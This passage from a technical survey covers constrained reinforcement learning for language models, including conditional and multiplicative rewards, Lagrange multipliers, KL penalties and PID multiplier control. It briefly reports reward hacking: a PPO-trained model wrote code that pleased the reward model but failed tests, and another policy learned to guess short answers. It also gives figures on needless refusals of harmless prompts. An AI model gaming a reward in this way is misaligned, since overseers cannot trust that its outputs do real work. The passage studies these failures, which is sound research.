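where $\bar y$ is a baseline response to the same prompt and $K_{\max}$ is the KL limit. This formula combines all three devices. The sigmoid levels off, the indicator makes the reward conditional on the judges, and the first factor shrinks it as the response becomes less typical of the reference model. CRPG then subtracts the average reward, so violating responses become less likely whenever some other response has earned a reward.

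Constrained online DPO (CODPO) pairs the highest-scoring response that satisfies the constraints with the lowest-scoring one that violates them, then takes a DPO step toward the first. Calibrated-regularized reward ranking fine-tuning (CRRAFT) discards responses that violate the constraints or exceed the KL limit. It then trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring response that remains, so the policy learns nothing directly from violations.

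Xu and colleagues also divided the prompts into five tasks, including general chat, instruction following, maths and code, and harmful requests. Each task had its own judges and optimizer settings, and used one of three reward models. General chat, instruction following, and maths and code shared the helpfulness model. They trained Llama 3 70B and compared the results with those of DPO and PPO.

| Measure | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
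|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat), win rate | 16.3% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 43.2% | 18.1% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| MATH, accuracy | 45% | 46% | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| HumanEval (code), no examples in the prompt | 59% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| HumanEval, four examples in the prompt | 70% | 66% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| Unsafe responses to adversarial prompts | 2% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
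| Refusals of harmless prompts | 17% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 24% |

PPO training lowered the model's HumanEval score from 15% to 0.6%, a fall that Xu and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. With four examples in the prompt, the PPO model still solved 66% of the problems. It could probably still program, but had learned to write answers that scored well with the reward model and failed the tests.

With the judges removed, CRPG's HumanEval score without examples also began to fall after about 180 of the 600 updates, so the judges, rather than the optimizer, seem to have prevented the collapse. But PPO used one reward model for all five tasks and never had access to the judges' results. No run added the test results to PPO's reward as a weighted term. The experiment is strong evidence for running code against tests during training, but it doesn't show that a conditional reward uses those tests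 better than a weighted sum would.

The optimizer also had a large effect on safety. All three versions used the same judges, but needless refusals ranged from 4% with CRPG to 24% with CODPO, and unsafe responses ranged from 5% with CRPG to 1% with CODPO. Withholding the reward from responses that violated a requirement did not by itself determine how often the trained model would violate it.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

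OpenAI used a product in training GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the reward for a response to a safety-related prompt is

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 1, a serious violation gets 0, and minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. A bare refusal therefore earns little even though it is perfectly safe. This gives the policy a reason to look for the most useful response it can safely give.

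Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy, but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores allows some trade-off between them. A response that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety gets a higher reward than a fully compliant one that scores 0.7 for helpfulness. Only a safety score of zero rules a response out. Multiplying the scores may be a sensible way to handle minor violations, but it is looser than a threshold.

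Human reviewers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. On prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

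These are good results for the whole training method, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers, which showed it how to give partial help. None of the models used a weighted sum of those scores.

There is more direct evidence from work on response length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the task reward by

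$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the response's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average for its group. With their $\alpha$ of 0.33, a correct response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length. When they subtracted a length penalty instead, responses quickly became shorter and task reward fell at every weight they tried.

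On a chat benchmark, ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the product, the average was 1,178 tokens and the score was slightly higher, at 92.8 compared with 90.6. But the length factor has no threshold, so a shorter correct answer always earns more, no matter how short the answers already are.

### When no response passes

The main objection to strict conditions is that a response can make progress on several requirements and still get zero reward. Suppose a policy meets each of three requirements 20% of the time, independently. Only 0.8% of its responses meet all three, and a group of 16 responses has about a 12% chance of containing one. In the remaining 88% or so of groups, all the rewards are zero, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

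Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that training can also go wrong in a less obvious way. They rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving maths problems and for using fewer than 200 tokens, combining the two rewards in several ways.

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
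| Weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| 1 if correct and short, otherwise 0 | 21.9% | 9 |
| Adaptive multiplier | 22.2% | 9 |
| 1 if correct and short, 0.5 if correct and long, otherwise 0 | 58.1% | 175 |

The strict conditional reward did no better than the sums. Long correct solutions earned nothing, while bare guesses were always short and occasionally right, so the policy learned to guess. Giving half the reward for a long correct solution kept most of the accuracy and cut the average length by 44%. The adaptive multiplier also failed, although multipliers did better than a multiplicative reward on a driving benchmark.

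The general form of this partial credit, for a main reward $R_P$ and a secondary reward $R_A$ that are each 0 or 1, is

$$R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda},$$

with a fixed $\lambda$ of 1 in these experiments. It requires the developer to know which reward should come first. Li, Woo and colleagues choose by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. In their tests this was always correctness, but they caution that a small change in the policy doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the developer wants.

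Partial credit suits brevity better than safety. A correct answer that runs too long is still useful, but a developer may not want to give any reward for correct instructions that are dangerous. Softer conditions can help when a requirement can be partly met. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cancels the reward if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, but allows one to be partly met. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies its reward by a factor for each kind of wasted or mistaken reasoning step, and keeps every factor above zero.

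Developers can also introduce conditions later, once the policy can meet them. *SCOPE-RL* uses its product only in the second stage of training. Xu and colleagues trained their model briefly with DPO before applying the judges, and it did better on all but one benchmark than a model that went straight from imitation training to the judges. They attribute the gain to the extra use of good preference data, though a model that passes the checks more often also gives the optimizer more to learn from.

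A requirement also stops affecting GRPO once every response in a group meets it, because it no longer distinguishes between them. *RuACT* (2026) treats this as a missed chance to improve the policy and adds up to three finer criteria that some of the responses still fail. But a developer who only needs the original requirement met would use a threshold because it stops adding pressure at that point.

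## Whether fixed weights can reach the constrained solution

If the multiplier in primal-dual training settles at 1.7, training with a fixed weight of 1.7 from the start would sometimes have reached the same solution. This depends on whether the weighted sum has a single best policy and whether the network can represent that policy.

### The convex case

Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints, but they also prove that the right fixed weight is enough in one class of problems. Suppose a developer wants to minimize a loss $f$ while keeping a cost $g$ at or below a limit. Suppose also that both functions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Under mild conditions, the constrained optimum $x^*$ has a multiplier $\lambda^*$ for which

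$$\nabla f(x^*) + \lambda^* \nabla g(x^*) = 0.$$

A small step from $x^*$ in any direction changes the loss and the weighted cost by equal and opposite amounts, so $x^*$ is a flat point of $f + \lambda^* g$. The sum is convex, and any flat point of a convex function is a minimum, so minimizing the sum with the weight fixed at $\lambda^*$ can give the constrained solution. If $f$ is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches, $x^*$ is the sum's only minimum.

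Reinforcement learning seems to fit this description. A policy's average reward is the sum of its responses' scores, each multiplied by that response's probability, so it is linear in the probabilities. The average cost is linear for the same reason. Linear functions are convex but not strictly convex, so the weighted sum of the two can have many minima.

### Two responses and one limit

Suppose a policy has two possible responses to a prompt. The risky one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the safe one has a reward and cost of 0, and the average cost may be at most 0.2. If $p$ is the probability of the risky response, the average reward and average cost both equal $p$, so the best policy that meets the limit has $p = 0.2$.

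With a fixed weight $w$ on cost, the total is $(1-w)p$. For any weight below 1, the best policy always gives the risky response, and for any weight above 1, it never does. At a weight of exactly 1, the total is zero for every $p$, so all policies are equally good. These include the constrained solution, as the convex result guarantees, but the objective does not favor 0.2 over any other value of $p$.

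Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement-learning researcher, called this the scalarization fallacy in his 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, which takes the same action every time it reaches a given state. In some constrained problems, however, every optimal policy randomizes, so freezing the multipliers at their optimal values does not always reduce a constrained problem to an ordinary one.

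His example has two states, left and right. In the left state, an agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 of the main reward and −1 of a second reward. In the right state, it earns 1 of each. The second reward must average at least zero, and only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left three-quarters of the time, the best policy moves right from there one-third of the time and averages 0.5 of the main reward. The only deterministic policy that meets the limit always stays, and it averages 0.25. The optimal multiplier is 1, which makes moving and staying equally good.

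Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who picks at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt. Similarly, many policies tie, but the constrained solution is the only one of them under which the multiplier would not change.

This problem can be much smaller for a language model trained on many prompts. The post also notes that a problem with $n$ constraints always has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most $n$ states. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with a safe response that has zero reward and zero cost, and a risky response that has a cost of 1. If the rewards for the risky responses are spread evenly between 0 and 2, then with a weight of 1.6 on the cost, the risky response scores higher than the safe one on about 200 prompts. The average cost is then about 0.2, without randomizing.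 But if rewards and costs can only be 0 or 1, many prompts may have the same ratio of reward to cost, and a small change in the weight can switch the preferred response on all of them at once.

### Problems with many steps

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves among three regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored regions and as much of the rest as possible in the third, which it has to cross to get from one monitored region to the other. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each region solves the problem, but no fixed combination of rewards for being in the three regions makes this policy the only optimal one.

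"State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning" shows that ordinary primal-dual training can also fail to reach the constrained solution, because at every step it solves a problem with fixed weights. The paper's method gives the policy the current multipliers as an input and keeps updating them while the agent is in use. The agent's behaviour then meets the limits over the long run, although the policy it follows at any given moment may not. Developers usually release a language model with fixed parameters and no multipliers that update during use, so this guarantee would not apply to it.

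In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) consider a broader class of goals, in which the agent minimizes a convex function of how often it takes each action in each state. This class includes constrained problems, imitating an expert, and exploring as evenly as possible. They prove that for some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies, again because every fixed reward has a deterministic optimum. Exploring evenly is the clearest case, since it requires randomness. They solve these problems with a game in which one player keeps changing the reward and the other keeps learning to maximize it. The average of the resulting policies approaches the solution, even if no individual policy does.

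Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply a stricter test: a single reward must rank all policies in the same order as a goal with several objectives. They prove that a reward can do this only if the goal amounts to a fixed weighting of the objectives. A goal that maximizes one reward once another has reached a threshold fails the test, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy already meets the threshold.

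They use this strict test because training rarely finds the global optimum, so the reward also needs to rank imperfect policies correctly. They note that a suitable reward would always exist if it only had to make a chosen deterministic policy optimal. Their theorem, like Bowling and colleagues' example, concerns the ranking of all policies, so some fixed weight could still make the constrained solution optimal.

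### What a KL term changes

Most training on human feedback also penalizes KL divergence from a reference model. In the two-response example, suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5 and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5. The best probability of the risky response is then

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1-w}{\beta}\right) = \sigma(2(1-w)),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Setting $p = 0.2$ gives $2(1-w) = \log(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.386$, so $w \approx 1.693$.

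| Weight on cost | Best probability of the risky response, no KL term | With a KL coefficient of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | any value | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1.693 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 |

The KL penalty grows faster as the policy moves further from the reference model, so the objective is curved and has a single peak. Raising the weight moves the peak gradually toward the safe response.

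The same thing happens with any number of responses. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a short derivation of the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which DPO also relies on. For one prompt, let $s(y) = r(y) - w\,c(y)$ be the combined score of a response. The objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[s(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}.$$

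The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives

$$\pi_w(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w).$$

The policy affects only the last term. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi_w$ is the only optimal policy.

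If the average cost of $\pi_w$ is exactly at the limit, then $\pi_w$ also solves the constrained problem, meaning it has the highest reward minus KL penalty of all the policies that meet the limit. Any other policy has a lower weighted total. If that policy also meets the limit, its cost is no higher than that of $\pi_w$, so its reward minus KL penalty must be lower.

As the weight rises, the average cost of $\pi_w$ falls smoothly if responses to some prompts differ in cost. So for any limit between the average cost at a weight of zero and the lowest average cost that the reference model's possible responses allow, some weight reaches it. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) extends the formula to several safety limits and shows that a model can be trained on the objectives one at a time, starting with the reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025)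 proves similarly that a limit on KL divergence has the same solution as a KL penalty with the right coefficient.

All of this assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response, that training finds the optimum, and that some policy does better than the limit requires. It also assumes a KL coefficient above zero, but many recipes for reasoning models omit the KL term.

### Computing the weight before training

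Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the formula to find the weight without training a policy. They minimize the function

$$D(w) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - w\,(c(x,y) - d)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $d$ is the limit on average cost. The expectations use only responses from the reference model, so a developer can sample and score these once and reuse them for many limits. The slope of $D$ at any weight equals the limit minus the average cost of $\pi_w$. In the two-response example, the slope at a weight of 1 is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so the minimum lies at a higher weight. At 1.693 the slope is zero.

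They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model that Safe RLHF also started from, with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They computed a weight for each of eight levels of safety improvement over the starting model, then used a version of DPO to train a model with each weight. The trained models' safety scores were close to the predictions, and the models nearly met their constraints. This is the best evidence that a fixed weight can reach a chosen limit with a real language model. However, the same cost model produced both the predictions and the scores, so the experiment can't show whether the responses were as safe as intended.

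The calculation also depends on sampling the responses that the best policy makes likely. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than the rest becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to them. If the reference model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, the best policy gives it about 69%. A sample of 128 responses from the reference model would probably miss it, and the computed weight would then be wrong. A larger coefficient reduces this problem because it keeps the best policy closer to the reference model.

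### When the network gets in the way

A developer adjusts the parameters of a network, and cannot set the probability of each response directly. Ramirez and colleagues use a one-parameter example to show how a fixed weight can then fail. The task is to choose $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to

$$\text{minimize } \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \varepsilon.$$

Over this range, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the solution is the largest $x$ allowed, $\arcsin \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $x$ is about 0.52 and the loss is about 0.87.

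With a fixed weight $w$, the objective is $\cos x + w \sin x$. Its graph is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. It equals 1 at $x = 0$ and $w$ at $x = \pi/2$. Any weight below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which is well below the limit but has the highest possible loss. Even the optimal multiplier for $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which is 0.58, gives $x = \pi/2$ when used as a fixed weight. An adaptive multiplier finds the constrained solution only if its updates are damped.

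Researchers disagree about whether fixed weights can reach the whole Pareto front for language models, the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights will miss parts of the front because the objectives are a highly non-convex function of a network's parameters. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) prove that with a KL penalty, varying the weight reaches the whole front. Their proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The objective is strictly convex in those frequencies, even though it is generally not convex in the policy's action probabilities.

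Non-convexity in the parameters does not by itself determine whether fixed weights can reach the constrained solution. In the cosine example, suppose $x$ could be random, with equal chances of being 0 or $\pi/2$. The average cost and average loss would both be 0.5, which meets the cost limit and is much better than the earlier loss of 0.87. Mixing the two endpoints gives a straight trade-off curve in place of the part that fixed weights could not reach.

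A language model chooses its responses at random, so it can mix two behaviours if its network is flexible enough to represent the mixture. The cosine example therefore applies more to small networks, or to training that adjusts only a few parameters, than to language models in general. Jiang and colleagues' proof assumes a policy with a separate entry for every state, which no language model has. Training can also get stuck before it reaches the best policy, whether the weight is fixed or adaptive. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, neither problem pushed the trained models far from the predictions.

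### How the right weight moves

Even if the right weight exists, it is specific to one combination of reward, reference model and KL coefficient. In the next table, one part of the two-response example changes at a time, while the limit stays at 0.2.

| Change | Weight that meets the limit exactly | Average cost if the weight stays at 1.693 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.693 | 0.20 |
| Reference model gives the risky response 80% of the time | 2.386 | 0.50 |
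| Reference model gives the risky response 20% of the time | 1.000 | 0.06 |
| Reward for the risky response doubles | 2.693 | 0.65 |
| KL coefficient falls to 0.05 | 1.069 | Almost 0 |

A developer who reused the old weight with a riskier starting model would end up at two and a half times the limit. With a safer starting model, the same weight would give up reward for more safety than the limit required. Ramirez and colleagues report that, for reasons like this, weights rarely transfer between problems, and that having several constraints makes this harder because the developer has to choose all the weights together.

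A small KL coefficient $\beta$ also makes the weight harder to set. In the example, when the coefficient is 0.5, any weight from 1.693 to 1.867 keeps the average cost between 0.15 and 0.20. When the coefficient is 0.05, the range of weights that does so shrinks to 1.069–1.087. Jiang and colleagues derive that, for problems with a single state, the policy's sensitivity to the weight is proportional to $1/\beta$.

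They also trained a 500-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for factual accuracy. With six evenly spaced reward weights and a KL coefficient of 0.05, the largest gap between neighbouring models' results was about six times the smallest. Choosing the weights to even out the gaps reduced this ratio to about three, although that estimate was very noisy. A developer who tries a few evenly spaced weights could easily miss the trade-off they want.

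### What the tuning experiments found

Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values from 0 to 100, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier. None of the fixed weights brought the probability within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The other five were too small for the multiplier to grow enough before training ended.

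The target average probability fell between the results of two consecutive fixed weights. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next value tried, 2.15, gave 75%. The adaptive multiplier settled at 1.83 and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight of 2.15.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well find a weight that hits the target. After results of 54% and 75%, an obvious next step would be to try a weight in between, such as 1.83. The experiment is good evidence that an adaptive multiplier needs less tuning, but it doesn't show that fixed weights can't reach this solution.

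They searched for a penalty weight that would remove half of a network's parameters. The first two of their seven runs, with penalty weights of 0.001 and 1, left 84.5% and 25.3% of the parameters active. Five more runs reached 50.5% at a weight of 0.221, slightly over the 50% limit but within their one-point tolerance.

They say the network that kept 25.3% of its parameters lost performance because of its extra sparsity, but its training accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 99.99% for the final network. A developer who only needed to remove half the parameters could have stopped after the second run. The other five runs were needed to get close to the limit, which in this case gained almost nothing.

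Both experiments are small classification tasks. The first uses a linear model and 400 data points, and the second uses a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Seven runs of that size take about an hour of computing.

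## How multipliers behave and fail during training

An adaptive multiplier saves developers from having to search for a weight, but it adds a second learning process, and the two processes can interfere with each other. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints but acknowledge that the methods for enforcing them often need tuning before they work. Developers can detect most of these problems by plotting the multiplier alongside the measured value of the constrained quantity.

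### Oscillation and overshoot

Because the multiplier is a running total of past errors, it reacts late. If a policy exceeds its limit by 0.3 for ten updates with a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.03 per update, or 0.3 in total. If the policy then settles 0.05 below the limit, the multiplier falls by only 0.005 per update and takes sixty updates to reverse the rise. Meanwhile, the penalty is higher than necessary, and the policy loses reward. Once the multiplier has fallen too far, violations return and the cycle can start again.

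Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this as a standard problem in control engineering. The multiplier acts as an integral controller, which responds only to accumulated error. It rises for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just when the cost has come back down to the limit, and it is only halfway down when the cost reaches its lowest point. The multiplier therefore trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

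Their remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional term and a derivative term to the integral one:

$$\lambda = \max\{0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the latest cost minus the limit, and $I$ is the running total of $\Delta$, with a floor of zero. $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the previous batch, or zero if the cost fell. The three coefficients are fixed, and setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the basic update. The next table uses the earlier worked example, with a limit of 0.1 and a $K_I$ of 1.

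| Measured violation rate | Multiplier with the integral term only | Multiplier with a $K_P$ of 0.5 added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.525 |

The proportional term raises the multiplier while the rate is above the limit and lowers it once the rate is below. The derivative term acts even earlier. If the rate rose from 0.05 to 0.09 in the next batch, the integral term would keep falling because 0.09 is still under the limit, but a $K_D$ of 1 would add the 0.04 increase to the multiplier.

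Stooke and colleagues also derive why the proportional term calms the oscillation. For minimizing a loss $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) = 0$ in very small steps, the parameters follow

$$\ddot{x} + \big(A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\big)\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g,$$

where dots denote rates of change over training, $\alpha$ is the multiplier's step size and $\beta$ is the strength of the proportional term. This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring, and the middle term acts as friction. Without the proportional term, all the friction comes from $A$, the curvature of the loss and the cost. The proportional term adds friction in the direction that changes the cost, and it can never reduce the total.

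In the cosine example from Ramirez and colleagues, negative curvature makes the friction negative, so an adaptive multiplier needs damping. They note that adding a proportional term is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, a classical technique that adds a penalty on the squared violation. They advise starting with the basic update and adding damping only if it oscillates.

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller with PPO in Safety Gym, where simulated robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. Under the basic update, the cost oscillated or overshot in most environments. Raising $K_I$ shrank the swings and eventually removed them, but the reward fell because the multiplier jumped between extremes from one batch to the next. With a proportional term and a moderate $K_I$, most of the swings disappeared and the reward stayed high. Total violations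 fell in all four environments where they compared settings, provided $K_I$ was below 0.1. In one of the harder environments, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

They scored each run by its total violations during training, which matter for a robot that can break. A language model's bad outputs during training usually harm nobody, so a developer has more reason to care about how the final model behaves than about every fluctuation in violations along the way.

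Reward model scores have no natural unit, so another result from Stooke and colleagues applies directly to them. If every reward is ten times larger, the multiplier must also be ten times larger, and the same controller settings act as if they were a tenth of their size. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, and training then looked almost the same across a hundredfold range of reward scales. For a large language model, measuring the two gradients separately would add computation.

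Researchers keep proposing more elaborate controllers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions updates based on active disturbance rejection control, another method from engineering. A developer can also leave the multiplier alone and reduce the harm it does when it lags. Liu, Zhao and colleagues, whose LACONIC method holds average length to a budget $B$, first subtracted $\lambda(L-B)/B$ from the reward of each response of length $L$. This penalty always favored shorter responses, even those already well within the budget. Early in training, responses became extremely short and the task reward dropped sharply.

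They then penalized only responses over the budget, using the same penalty as before, and training became stable. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, the final model solved 48.3% of problems across four mathematics benchmarks, and its responses averaged 2,119 tokens. The model trained with the original penalty solved 47.4%, and its responses averaged 3,281 tokens despite the early collapse.

The change can reduce reward because short responses no longer offset long ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of their method with rewards of 0 or 1, the lost reward is at most the budget divided by the maximum length. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of about 4,000, that allows a loss of about half the total possible reward. They describe the bound as loose, and the measured results are much better evidence for the method.

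### A multiplier that never stops growing

If no policy can meet the limit, the basic update never stops raising the multiplier. For example, if the cost stays 0.2 above the limit and the step size is 0.1, the multiplier grows by 0.02 per update and reaches 20 after a thousand updates. If training divides the combined signal by $1+\lambda$, as Safe RLHF does, the task reward then has a weight of less than 5%, and the policy loses nearly all its usefulness without meeting the limit.

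Ramirez and colleagues point out that this growth is a useful diagnostic. However, a multiplier can also be rising at the end of a run because its step size was too small. The cost curve helps separate the two cases. If the cost is still falling, the multiplier may need more time or larger steps. If the cost has been flat while the multiplier doubled, the model probably can't meet the limit on those prompts, and the developer should relax the limit or change the training data.

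The total can also grow too fast when the limit is achievable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, found that it shot up when the limit was tight and the starting policy was unsafe, and that PID control did not cure the oscillation in their robot tasks. They replaced the running total with a weighted average:

$$I \leftarrow I + w(\Delta - I), \qquad 0 < w \le 1.$$

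If the excess stays at 0.4, the ordinary total grows by 0.4 per update, while the average never passes 0.4. But this formula cannot keep the multiplier positive when the policy stays exactly at its limit, because $\Delta$ is then zero and both the average and the multiplier decay to zero. If a task needs a multiplier of 2 and $K_P + K_I$ is 10, the cost settles 0.2 above the limit. Stooke and colleagues kept the ordinary integral term because it removes this violation.

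### Caps and what they give up

The simplest protection against runaway growth is a maximum value. Ji and colleagues used one to prevent collapse, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues derive theirs from the task. A correct response that exceeds the budget scores $1 - \lambda(L-B)/B$, and a wrong one within the budget scores 0. To keep every correct response ahead of a short wrong one, the multiplier must stay below

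$$\Lambda = \frac{B}{L_{\max} - B},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length. With a budget of 1,500 and a maximum of 4,000 tokens, this is 0.6. In most of their experiments on step size they used a cap of 0.3, so even the longest correct response still scored 0.5.

A cap can quietly turn the limit into a suggestion. With a maximum multiplier of $\Lambda$, the inner minimization from the Lagrangian gives

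$$\min_{0 \le \lambda \le \Lambda} \big[J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)\big] = J_R - \Lambda \max\{0,\; J_C - d\}.$$

The smallest value is at $\lambda = 0$ if the cost is within the limit and at $\lambda = \Lambda$ otherwise. The right-hand side is the rectified penalty that Pandit and colleagues used, with the cap as its coefficient. In the earlier example of that penalty, holding the cost at 0.1 required a coefficient of 1.8, and a coefficient of 1.5 left the cost at 0.25. A cap of 1.5 would therefore also leave the cost at 0.25.

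*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for several constraints: restricting the multipliers to a bounded set leaves the problem unchanged if the set contains an optimal combination of multipliers and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. A developer rarely knows the optimal multipliers in advance, so they usually can't be sure that a cap is high enough. A cap also makes an impossible limit harder to detect, because a multiplier that sits at its maximum while the cost stays too high could also mean that the cap is too low. The developer may need another run with a higher cap to find out.

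Other methods bound the weights without an explicit maximum. Moskovitz and colleagues pass each multiplier through a sigmoid, which gives each constraint a weight between 0 and 1. The main objective's weight is the number of constraints minus the sum of those weights. With many constraints, the main objective can far outweigh a violated one. If one of ten is violated and the other nine have weights near zero, the violated constraint's weight is at most 1 and the main objective's is about 9.

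Girgis and colleagues instead use a softmax, so that the weights on the reward and all the constraints are positive and sum to 1. One badly violated constraint can then take almost all the weight. The weights stay bounded, but the ratio of a constraint's weight to the reward's can still grow as large as needed to enforce the constraint. A constraint that is impossible to satisfy could therefore leave the reward with almost no weight.

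### Momentum and false readings

Many optimizers use momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one. Moskovitz and colleagues found that this made multipliers "sticky", so they stayed high for too long after the policy met a constraint and low for too long after it broke one. Suppose the optimizer keeps 90% of its previous movement at each update, and that movement has built up to 3 because the cost has long been 0.3 above the limit. If the cost then drops to 0.05 below the limit, the multiplier keeps rising for another 18 updates. If the optimizer keeps only 10%, as in their experiments, the multiplier starts falling immediately.

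Under the basic update, the multiplier stops rising when the cost falls below the limit. If the plot shows it still rising after that, momentum or some other delay is probably responsible. The sigmoid can also delay the weight's decrease, because it is nearly flat at its ends. At an input of 4, its slope is about one-fourteenth of its slope at 0, so a weight close to 1 falls slowly.

A multiplier can also respond to a violation that isn't happening. Moskovitz and colleagues at first used a value function to estimate whether the policy was meeting each constraint. Its predictions were poor early in training, so some multipliers moved in the wrong direction and learning slowed. The team then switched to using the rewards the policy actually collected. Zhang and colleagues blame a similar problem on estimating costs from data generated by older policies.

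Methods based on GRPO avoid this error because they have no value function and score each finished response. A developer using PPO can compare the value function's estimate with the measured average cost on the same batch. If one is above the limit and the other is below it, the multiplier update should use the measured cost.

### Noise from small batches

Even a direct measurement is noisy when the batch is small. If the true violation rate is 10%, the measured rate in a batch of 16 independent responses has a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. With 1,024 responses, it is below 1 point. Rare violations are harder to measure. If 1% of responses are harmful, about 53% of batches of 64 contain none, and the multiplier falls after each of those batches.

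Ramirez and colleagues list this noise among the main obstacles to routine use, because the multiplier keeps fluctuating when it should settle. Unlike oscillation caused by lag, these fluctuations have no regular period, and they shrink when the developer measures the cost on more responses. Smaller steps and moving averages also reduce them. Safe RLHF averages recent costs, and Stooke and colleagues smooth the inputs to their proportional and derivative terms.

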